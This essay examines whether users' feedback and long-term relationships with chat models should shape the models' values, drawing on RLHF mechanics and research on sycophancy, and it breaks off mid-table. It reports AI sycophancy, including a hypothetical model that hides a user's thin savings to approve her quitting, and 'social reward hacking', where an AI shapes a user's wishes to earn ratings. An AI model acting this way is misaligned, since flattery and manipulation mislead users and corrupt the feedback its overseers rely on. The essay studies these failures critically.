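# Should Users' Relationships With an AI Model Shape Its Values Through Feedback?

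## How can one person's feedback reach a model's values?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to large language models, which are programs that produce text, through chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some return every night and treat the model as a friend, confidant or partner. The companies that run these services can record how users react (a thumbs-up, a heart, another visit the next day) and train later versions of the model on those reactions. Researchers disagree about where that leads. Feedback from people who are attached to a model might push it towards flattery, but might also push it towards care, meaning attention to what is good for a user by standards she would accept on informed reflection, even if she doesn't welcome that attention now. A more basic question is whether such feedback should shape a model's values at all.

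Ruth, a hypothetical user, has talked to the same model nearly every night for seven months. One evening she mentions that her savings would cover about two months' rent. A little later she writes that she can't face her job any more and asks whether to quit. The model replies that she has earned a fresh start, without mentioning her savings. Ruth likes the answer and gives it a thumbs-up.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

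A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that turn its input text into the next piece of text. Companies first set the weights by pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of writing. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on examples of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

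The scores have to come from somewhere. A proof checker can score mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for advice about a job, so companies train a second model on human judgments. In the usual set-up a rater, someone whom the company asks to judge responses, compares two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Records of such choices are preference data. A reward model learns to give every answer a number in such a way that the numbers reproduce the choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

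P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score. When the scores are equal, the formula predicts that each response wins half the time. It predicts that A wins 73% of the time with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. The formula doesn't record why the rater preferred A, so accuracy, kindness and flattery all count toward a single score.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the step in which those scores train the first model. If training chased the score alone, the model would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happened to overrate, so the objective includes a brake:

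maximize: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the old model's. The number β sets the optimization pressure. A large β weakens the KL penalty, so training pushes harder towards high-reward responses.

A thumbs-up gives less information than a comparison, because Ruth saw only one answer. But OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, that company similarly stores the whole conversation, for up to five years, but removes the link to the user's ID and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Under those rules, Ruth's rating would come with that one chat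 but not the rest of her seven months of conversations.

Companies handle this feedback differently, and most say little about how. Meta is an exception, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it used the heart, a reaction similar to a thumbs-up that users of the Meta AI chatbot can put on a response. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none, so the lack of a heart counted against a response. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team oversampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the one million examples. The team then trained a fairly small reward model on these examples to estimate the chance that a response would receive a heart.

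The team then trained a larger chat model against three reward models at once. Helpfulness counted for 0.7 and safety for 0.3, while hearts counted for 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different versions. For each prompt the model drafted four responses, and each update favoured the one that scored best. This was repeated for about ten thousand rounds. Meta then randomly assigned users to the competing versions and compared their reactions. In this process, Ruth's tap would slightly change an estimate of what people like, which would slightly change the model's weights without teaching it anything about Ruth.

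### Four routes from a relationship to behaviour

Training on pooled feedback is the most roundabout way for Ruth's relationship to affect the model's answers. Three others work on her conversations alone.

| Route | Whose answers change | How long the effect lasts | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Ruth's | Until she starts a new chat | Ruth |
| Memory placed in the input | Ruth's | Until an update or deletion removes the note | Ruth, through her settings |
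| A reward model or adapter for one user | Ruth's | As long as the company keeps it in use | The company, by removing it |
| Pooled feedback in the shared model | Everyone's | Until the company replaces that version | The company |

**The current conversation.** The model's weights stay fixed while Ruth types, but each turn's input includes everything she and the model have written so far, and that alone can change its answers substantially. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models discuss moral dilemmas and safety queries with another model for up to ten rounds, then repeated the opening question. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when the other model set out to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. These were 2025 models talking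 with other models, so the rates are weak evidence of how much Ruth could change a model's answers.

Emotional conversations seem to move a model away from its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports measurements inside three open-weight models, along a direction that separates the default assistant from characters such as a hermit or a bard. The models drifted away from the assistant end in simulated therapy-like conversations but mostly stayed near it when helping with coding and writing. The user's latest message largely predicted the next response's position along this direction, which suggests that changing the subject can bring a model back within the same chat.

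**Memory.** ChatGPT keeps notes that can carry this influence into new chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories and connected files among the material that can shape later responses. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that compiles memories from many conversations without the user asking, and shows her a summary that she can correct. If Ruth deletes a chat, a saved memory from it can survive, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. Experiments have found that a user profile in the input can increase unwarranted agreement, even though the model's weights are the same for Ruth as for anyone else.

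**Training for one user.** A company could go further and train a personal reward model or an adapter for Ruth alone. A personal reward model could pick the draft she would probably like from among several. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests reward models that adjust to a new user from a few of that person's choices; in one of its datasets, each new user supplied 50 preference pairs. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the service would load on top of the shared ones for her conversations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that this kind of training can alter reasoning patterns that are hard to change through notes in the input. If that is right, an adapter could give Ruth a model with different values from her neighbour's. Removing the adapter would restore the shared model exactly.

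**Pooled feedback.** Ruth's reaction affects what strangers receive only through pooled feedback. Companies can train a model on a batch of feedback before releasing it, or keep training it while it is in use, which is called online learning. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model on users' interactions and produces a new version every five hours.

Ruth cannot take her contribution back. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that opting out keeps her chats out of future training runs, but the data remain in models already trained. Only the company can reverse the change, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025.

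One rating among millions should count for almost nothing. But in experiments on small models, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred ratings from one user could change what the model told everyone. And if a hundred thousand people in Ruth's position reward the same kind of answer, their ratings add up instead of being diluted.

Information from the private routes can also enter the public one. When the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models, so a note saved for Ruth's convenience can become part of the data used to improve them.

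### Values and tone

After seven months, the model may well address Ruth more warmly than it would a stranger. That warmth is part of its tone. Its values are what it consistently gives weight to across situations, such as honesty or a user's long-term good. They show in whether it follows a sympathetic opening with a reminder about the rent or says nothing about it.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' values change during post-training. They asked models 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics at successive points in the process and collected five answers to each. Another model then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They treated the averages of these probabilities across all the questions on a topic as the model's value on it, and a lasting shift in those averages as a change of value.

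Supervised fine-tuning established most of the pattern of support early on. Further training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, raised average support on abortion and immigration by 0.02 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the algorithm. The paper calls such changes minimal, but that description is generous for climate change, where two of the three algorithms raised support by 0.20 and 0.27.

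The shifts were probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ mostly in length, tone and style. So the team built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model, raised the model's support on immigration by 0.53. An RLHF algorithm with the KL penalty barely changed the model's support, though the change was larger when the team weakened the penalty.

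What the model learns from Ruth's thumbs-up therefore depends partly on how the answers people like differ from the ones they don't. If the liked answers are only warmer, training on them makes the model warmer. If they also tend to leave out awkward facts about money, the model can learn to leave those out too.

Political stances are a rough stand-in for honesty or concern for a user, and a model may not act on the values it endorses. *STONIC* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in isolation with their choices when values conflict, and with their free answers. Endorsement predicted the later choice under every check in 10 model configurations. Seven others failed at least one check, and 18 lacked usable data.

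Researchers would need more than a friendlier transcript to show that user feedback had changed a model's values. They would compare the versions from before and after training in fresh conversations without memory, so that any difference had to come from the weights. The test cases would extend well beyond Ruth and her job to people such as patients or students with a weak essay, and some would involve honest answers that users were likely to rate lower. Asking both versions for the same brisk tone would also help. If the newer version still left out the unwelcome fact, more than its tone would have changed.

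### When agreement is sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. This definition follows *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). Under it, agreement alone does not prove sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees with her is being sycophantic, but the same reply would be genuine agreement if she had said 6.

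Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message signals. This suits their mathematics but doesn't cover questions without a factually correct answer, such as whether to quit a job. Bhattacharjee and colleagues account for such questions by sorting claims into seven kinds, including value-based claims and personal experiences that no outsider can verify. A user who writes "I dread Monday mornings" needs acknowledgment, while one who writes "My savings will last a year" may need help with the arithmetic. Their automated grader flags responses that fail to challenge a claim in need of correction. It also counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate mistake, so a model can't do better simply by being contrarian. The grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples, although three of the paper's own authors supplied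 those labels.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a test that fits Ruth's case more closely, with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting an important caveat. Warmth and empathy do not meet the third condition by themselves. Ruth clearly hopes for a yes, and the model gives her one. The answer is sycophantic because it ignores the two months' rent she had mentioned that same evening. If she had told the model about a year's savings and a signed offer from another employer, the same encouragement could have been sound advice, yet her thumbs-up would look identical in the data.

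## Why would anyone want relationships to shape a model's values?

A company that ignores its users still has to get its model's values from someone, and the other people it could turn to know much less about Ruth than she does. This is a reason to let her feedback shape those values, even though the same thumbs-up can follow good advice or bad.

### The case for learning from users

Ruth knows how her job affects her sleep, what she could live on, and whether "I can't face it" means a bad week or a bad year. A paid rater who reads one exchange knows none of this, and usually judges it by guidelines the company wrote. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "tyranny of the crowdworker". Projects at the time typically relied on fewer than 100 raters, mostly based in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another,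 about 20 workers supplied 80%. Those models were already personalized, in effect, to a few people who would never have to live with the advice. A larger group of raters would be more representative but still wouldn't know Ruth. Meta's researchers made a related argument for learning from users instead of expert raters.

A long history also reveals needs that are hard to see in a single exchange. If Ruth says one evening that she wants to quit, she seems to be asking about work. Seven months of conversations might show that she says this whenever her manager criticises her and that the feeling passes in two days, or that she has wanted to leave since the first week and kept finding reasons to stay. She would need a different answer in each case. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their everyday interactions so that an AI can act on the underlying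 need. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, suggest that an AI in a lasting relationship could help a person "become more of who they want to be", for instance by offering evidence and sound arguments for a change the person has asked for help with.

A company that fixes a model's values is imposing them too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, describes good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom, rather than as a fixed list of correct values. Anthropic still chose that description. An article in Lawfare calls the document "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. A user who thinks a decision to quit belongs partly to her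 family had no say in that choice. If users' reactions could never affect the model's values, the company's choice would stand no matter how badly it suited them.

The 2023 paper favors adaptation within limits. It separates the personalization of knowledge, style and values, and pairs many of the benefits with risks. A model that fits its user better is more useful to her and gives her more control, but she may come to depend on it, or it may reinforce her biases. Giving feedback is also unpaid work. For society, the paper warns of polarization, and *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that the benefits may go mainly to people who are good with technology. The proposed remedy has three tiers: governments set limits that nobody may cross, companies add their own restrictions, and users adjust the model within what remains.

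This proposal would give each user a personalized branch of a single model, which limits what the argument can show. Ruth's knowledge of her own life is a good reason to let her change her own branch, but a much weaker reason to let her change the model her neighbour uses, since she knows nothing about his savings or his job. To justify pooling feedback, many users' reactions together would also have to reveal some general lesson that raters miss, such as that people in distress want the model to listen before it advises. That seems plausible for lessons about how to help, but less so for lessons about what people should want. Users also disagree about what people should want, so someone would have to decide how to weigh their views.

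### When the model changes what the user wants

After seven months of nightly conversation, the model may have helped to form Ruth's wishes, which have so far been treated here as facts it can discover. This is the concern behind socioaffective alignment, the term Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2025 for aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other. A relationship can change both what the user wants and how she judges the model's answers, so the goal of training and the feedback meant to measure it can shift together.

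They call the resulting failure "social reward hacking". It happens when an AI uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, though some companies do seem to aim for something close to it. The paper quotes the chief executive of Replika, a companion app, on the appeal of something "that never criticises you". There is also direct evidence that a model's manner can shift what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), conversations with a relationship-seeking AI raised participants' intention to seek AI companionship by about 5.8 percentage points.

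If a model can create the wants that it goes on to satisfy, a satisfied user proves little. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this objection a mathematical form. Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In their version the reward depends on the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ. An AI that maximizes the approval it receives at each moment is then maximizing, over three months:

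total = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + R(θ₃, a₃)

Here a₁ is what the AI does in the first month, and θ₁ is the user's state when she judges it.

Suppose the model can either reassure Ruth or be frank with her about money. At first, she scores a month of frankness at +1 and a month of reassurance at −2. But one month of reassurance permanently changes her scores to +3 for reassurance and −1 for frankness. A reflective Ruth, who knows her finances, understands how the model has affected her and has had time to think, would score frankness at +2 and reassurance at −1.

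| Who judges | Three months of reassurance | Three months of frankness | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Ruth | −6 | +3 | Frankness |
| Later Ruth | +9 | −3 | Reassurance |
| Reflective Ruth | −3 | +6 | Frankness |
| Ruth as she is each month | +4 | +3 | Reassurance |

The last row shows the scores that training on her reactions would use. Reassurance scores -2 in the first month, while she still dislikes it, and 3 in each of the next two. Over only two months, frankness would have scored higher, by 2 points to 1. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for simple cases where a person can change from one reward function to another but not back. If the changed person would give higher average rewards in the long run, the best strategy over a long enough period is to change the person. Shortening the period doesn't reliably prevent this, because some influence raises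 rewards immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets the first click and loses trust only later.

Choosing one Ruth and serving her wishes doesn't solve the problem either. A model that always serves the earlier Ruth can keep her stuck in her old outlook. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, so it keeps encouraging them, even though he might have come to question them. Serving the later Ruth rewards the model for turning Ruth into that person. Someone would have to decide what the reflective Ruth thinks before a model could serve her, even though serving her sounds like the best option.

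The paper's most cautious proposal lets the AI act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI at all. If doing nothing scores zero, neither policy in the table passes. One month of reassurance and two of frankness would barely pass, with totals of 0, +1 and +3 for the earlier, later and reflective Ruth. In several of the paper's examples, only inaction passes. The researchers compared eight objectives, and each either rewarded influence that the person might reject or was too cautious to be of much use.

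We also can't tell from the numbers whether the change was bad. Suppose the earlier Ruth disliked reassurance because she thought she deserved blame, and she learned to accept it through a month of kindness. The first two rows of the table would be the same, yet many people would side with the later Ruth. So the objection establishes only that we can't tell from a person's approval whether a relationship has corrupted her wishes.

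### Ratings as evidence of something else

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences would make a poor target even if they never changed. Like a reward model's score, a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Ruth may have liked the "fresh start" answer because she values courage, or because she was tired and it was short, and these reasons would favor different answers next time. A thumbs-up shows only her choice, which is the last of three stages in the paper's model of a decision. Before choosing, a person evaluates the options by several values and weighs those values against each other as far as she can.

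Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with the standards of its role, much as people judge a doctor by the standards of medicine. A good assistant stays uncertain about what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF already works a little like this, because companies often ask raters whether an answer is truthful or helpful rather than whether they personally want it.

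On this view, learning what Ruth prefers is separate from learning how to assist people well. Her history can inform the model about her preferences without setting the standard for good assistance, and her ratings become evidence about whether the model assisted her well. The proposal still needs an account of which changes in her values count as manipulation. It also brings back the complaint about imposed values, since someone has to write the standard. The proposal calls for everyone affected to negotiate it, which is very different from how companies write such documents now.

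### Telling care from flattery

Whoever writes the standard will need signs of care that an observer can check. Nearly two thousand years ago, the Greek writer Plutarch faced this problem in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (1927 translation), where he tried to explain how to tell a flatterer from a friend. Both are pleasant company, so he distinguishes them by what the pleasure is for. He compares them to a perfume and a medicine, which may both smell sweet, though only the medicine is meant to heal.

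Purpose is harder to identify in a model. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that the word "sycophant" presupposes motives, which a language model does not have, and draws attention away from the reward structures that made flattering answers normal. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) also warns against applying human concepts of flattery to models unchanged. But most of Plutarch's tests depend on conduct, which an observer can watch without determining what a model intends.

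One test is whether the model is frank even when that may lose it approval. Plutarch compares a friend to a physician, who gives a soothing remedy when that will help and a bitter one when it won't. A clever flatterer knows that people associate frankness with friendship, so he fakes a harmless kind of it. The observer should therefore look at cases where honesty is likely to earn a worse rating, as when Ruth hopes for a yes and the model knows about the rent. Harshness alone doesn't count as care, and Plutarch thinks it shameful to "cause pain without profit" just to avoid looking like a flatterer.

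Steadiness is easier to test in a model than in a courtier. Plutarch advises pretending to change your mind, because a flatterer will change his too and claim he thought so all along. With a model, an observer can present the same facts about Ruth's job and savings twice, once with her elated and once with her in despair. The model's tone should differ between the two, but its advice should differ only if her mood bears on the decision.

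*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) similarly instructs an automated grader to flag a model that changes its position when the user pushes back without new evidence. The grader also flags outsized praise, but exempts flattery the user explicitly asked for. That exemption makes sense for someone who wants a pep talk before an interview, but it also covers a request to "always agree with me", which the later Ruth might well make because of what months of reassurance did to her.

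Plutarch thinks the greatest difference between a friend and a flatterer is how they treat a person's other friends. A real friend wants her to have many, while a flatterer drives them off, like the bad painter who told his servant to keep live cocks away from his painting of cocks. We can apply this test to a model by asking whether it encourages Ruth to call her sister or makes the call seem unnecessary. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI told to affirm users' views with a neutral one that had the same instructions on tone and style. The result in its title suggests that constant agreement can weaken other relationships even if the AI never disparages them. Plutarch's test also requires judgment, because caring about someone with an abusive partner doesn't mean supporting that relationship.

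Finally, an observer can ask the user later whether she is glad the model treated her as it did. Given what Carroll and colleagues showed, the model may have shaped her answer, so a yes alone isn't enough. Her answer counts for more if she has spent time away from the model, has learned what it left out and understands how it influenced her.

A model might pass any one of these tests by accident or by a trick, for example by being blunt with everyone or persuading Ruth to be grateful. Passing all of them would be much harder without giving real weight to what is good for her. But ordinary feedback contains little of the evidence these tests require. The benefits of AI companionship appear immediately in satisfaction and engagement, as *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) observes, while its effect on long-term relational health is much harder for current training methods to detect.

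### Who may overrule Ruth?

All of these tests let someone decide that Ruth's approval doesn't count. If she likes the reassurance, and an observer replies that a more reflective Ruth would not, she can fairly ask what gives the observer the authority to decide that. The more reflective Ruth is hypothetical, so she can't object when someone uses her supposed views to overrule the real one. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an AI may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing.

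Whether this is paternalism depends on what the model does with the judgment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions: an act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do her good. Telling Ruth that her savings cover two months' rent meets at most the last condition, since she can still quit and now knows a relevant fact. Refusing to draft her resignation letter until she has saved more could meet all three. Quiet steering, such as dwelling on stories of people who regretted quitting, falls between these cases. *Internal and External Paternalism* explicitly includes interference with a person's decision-making in its definition, so it would cover such steering even though Ruth remains free to act.

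Defenders of the tests can therefore reply that care requires frankness but not control. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational AI should have fiduciary duties, which would require it to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer does a client's. The paper considers critics who expect such an AI to refuse when a user asks for tips on the best vape. It answers that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority. A model in that role could mention the health risk and still leave the choice to the user. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that, in emotionally sensitive conversations, overriding a person's intent damages autonomy and trust, while uncritical compliance abandons the duty of care. It adds that current methods offer little guidance on the options in between. In Ruth's case, one such option might be to mention the two months' rent once, ask whether she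 has other income, and help with the letter if she still wants to send it.

This reply works better for a single conversation than for training. Ruth can hear the reminder and ignore it. When a company trains the shared model to be frank in ways that users rate poorly, it decides for everyone which unwelcome facts the model should mention, and users can't easily see this. *Behavior Latticing* warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which hides subjective judgments, and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes.

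Asking for consent in advance would make the judgment more visible, but a person's earlier and later wishes would still conflict. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If Alice can cancel the instruction whenever she likes, it does little to protect her from the temptation she foresaw. If she can't, the assistant must overrule her present wishes because of a decision she no longer agrees with.

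## Do the people who rate answers reward flattery?

Nobody would need to overrule Ruth if people reliably approved of honest answers. Many researchers have assumed since 2023 that they don't, but newer data are more mixed.

### What researchers concluded in 2023

The assumption owes much to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), who tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five tended to favour the user's view. They praised an argument more when the user said she liked it, and they often gave up correct answers under mild pressure. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had used human feedback in training all five, so the team looked for a cause in preference data.

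"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers hired by Anthropic chose between two answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a worker preferred an answer, holding the others equal. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences raised the chance, and its effect was consistently among the largest, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also raised the chance.

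In a separate test, crowdworkers chose between two replies to a user who stated a misconception. One reply agreed persuasively with the misconception, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They didn't hold the misconceptions, and they had no internet access. Their errors therefore show that a well-written falsehood can fool a rater, but not that people reward a model for agreeing with them.

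Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that later papers often treated preference training as the main cause without testing earlier stages. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average in those four.

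This result doesn't rule out that raters reward flattery. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training data still scored higher than the rejected ones along an internal direction that the team had linked to sycophancy. The models were also small, and some of their fine-tuning examples came from larger models. Those larger models had gone through preference training, so raters' tastes could have entered through the examples they wrote.

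### Was the user right?

The 2023 regression did not separate agreement with a user's correct beliefs from agreement with mistaken ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta did so with the grader described earlier, which first classifies the user's claim as valid or not, then rates each reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim.

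The three were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, whose 3,603 paid raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They chose among four answers, and the Meta team split these into pairs.

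The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Paid crowdworkers | Volunteer visitors | Paid raters in five countries |
| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
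| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This preference is modest, and much of it appears where agreement is appropriate. If a user correctly says that antibiotics don't cure colds, a rater who prefers the answer that agrees with her isn't rewarding flattery.

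The bottom row, which covers invalid moral or interpersonal claims, is more worrying. In one example from the study's guidelines, a man whose landlord ignored black mold plans to ruin the landlord's ratings using several accounts. A good reply sympathizes with him and objects to the fake reviews. On claims of this kind, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while HH-RLHF's workers barely favored it. Community Alignment's margin was −2.3, but the study reports any category with more than 100 pairs, so a margin that small may be chance. It's safer to read it as no preference than as a preference for correction.

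The difference is smaller on the grader's yes-or-no flag for missing corrections. Preferred answers failed to make a needed correction slightly more often than the alternatives, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They strongly challenged something valid less often, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. In Chatbot Arena, this second difference was about twice the first. Part of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of wrongful correction.

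In the comparison with human labels mentioned earlier, the automated grader was right about 92% of the time, and in all 24 of its errors it flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the human judges saw none. On another 99 examples, labelled by experts, it was right 92.9% of the time. But these checks cover only the yes-or-no flag, and the margins in the table depend on the finer agreeability scale. When the team repeated the analysis with two other models as graders, any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable in only 54% to 61% of pairs.

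All three graders still found a positive overall margin in all three datasets, at 7 to 11 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment. The direction of the overall result is therefore fairly certain. The figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain because the repeat analysis covered only the overall margins.

### Why the three groups differed

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters understood their task differently. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like and may vote for the answer they enjoy. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agree well with experts' votes, but *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that the platform gives visitors no reason to vote carefully. Random votes would favor neither answer, so they would make the Arena margins smaller than attentive voters' real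 preference.

Anthropic's workers also wrote their own messages, but they were paid and given instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says the company told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. This may be why they showed so little preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. But the instruction could help only when workers noticed a problem. Anthropic didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work.

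The Community Alignment raters had less personal stake in the claims. Researchers had written the opening message in many of their conversations, so raters were often judging replies to somebody else's problem. Zhang and colleagues also paid the raters $28 to $90 an hour, trained them and tested their attention.

The answers were different too. Zhang and colleagues had found that 21 language models gave such similar answers to everyday prompts that raters couldn't express many of their values by choosing among them. So for each opening message, they had one model write three answers reflecting diverse values, and added an ordinary answer as the fourth. Two answers that differ over religion or tradition may agree with the user equally, which would help explain why 70% of the pairs tied on agreeability, but not why raters split almost evenly on the rest.

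Language doesn't seem to explain the small margin, which was +0.7 in the English part of the dataset. But an average near zero can hide opposite preferences. Even in this carefully built dataset, American raters rewarded agreement with invalid factual claims, with a margin of +10.1, while the margin was −14.2 on contested claims that users made about themselves.

Two other results are relevant to someone like Ruth. Raters leaned more towards validation when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The three groups also differed in how their preferences changed when wrongly agreeing could do more harm. Between low and high stakes, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. These differences mean that no single number can describe how much people in general like flattery. They don't isolate the effect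 of a rater's role, because the datasets contain different questions and answers.

Most of these conversations weren't requests for personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examines 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In Ruth's case, this would mean that raters reward a warmer, more tentative answer but don't particularly reward one that ignores her savings.

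### When the advice is about your own conflict

Preference datasets can't show why a rater chose an answer. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the model that writes better may also be more agreeable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to receive affirming or disapproving advice. Their three experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

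In two of the experiments, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, forum readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the writer's conduct or sided with the forum readers. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm what the person had done or to disapprove of it.

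People rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming adviser more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions, by about 13% in the live chats. The advice also changed how they saw the dispute.

| Effect of affirming advice, compared with disapproving advice | Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
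|---|---|---|---|
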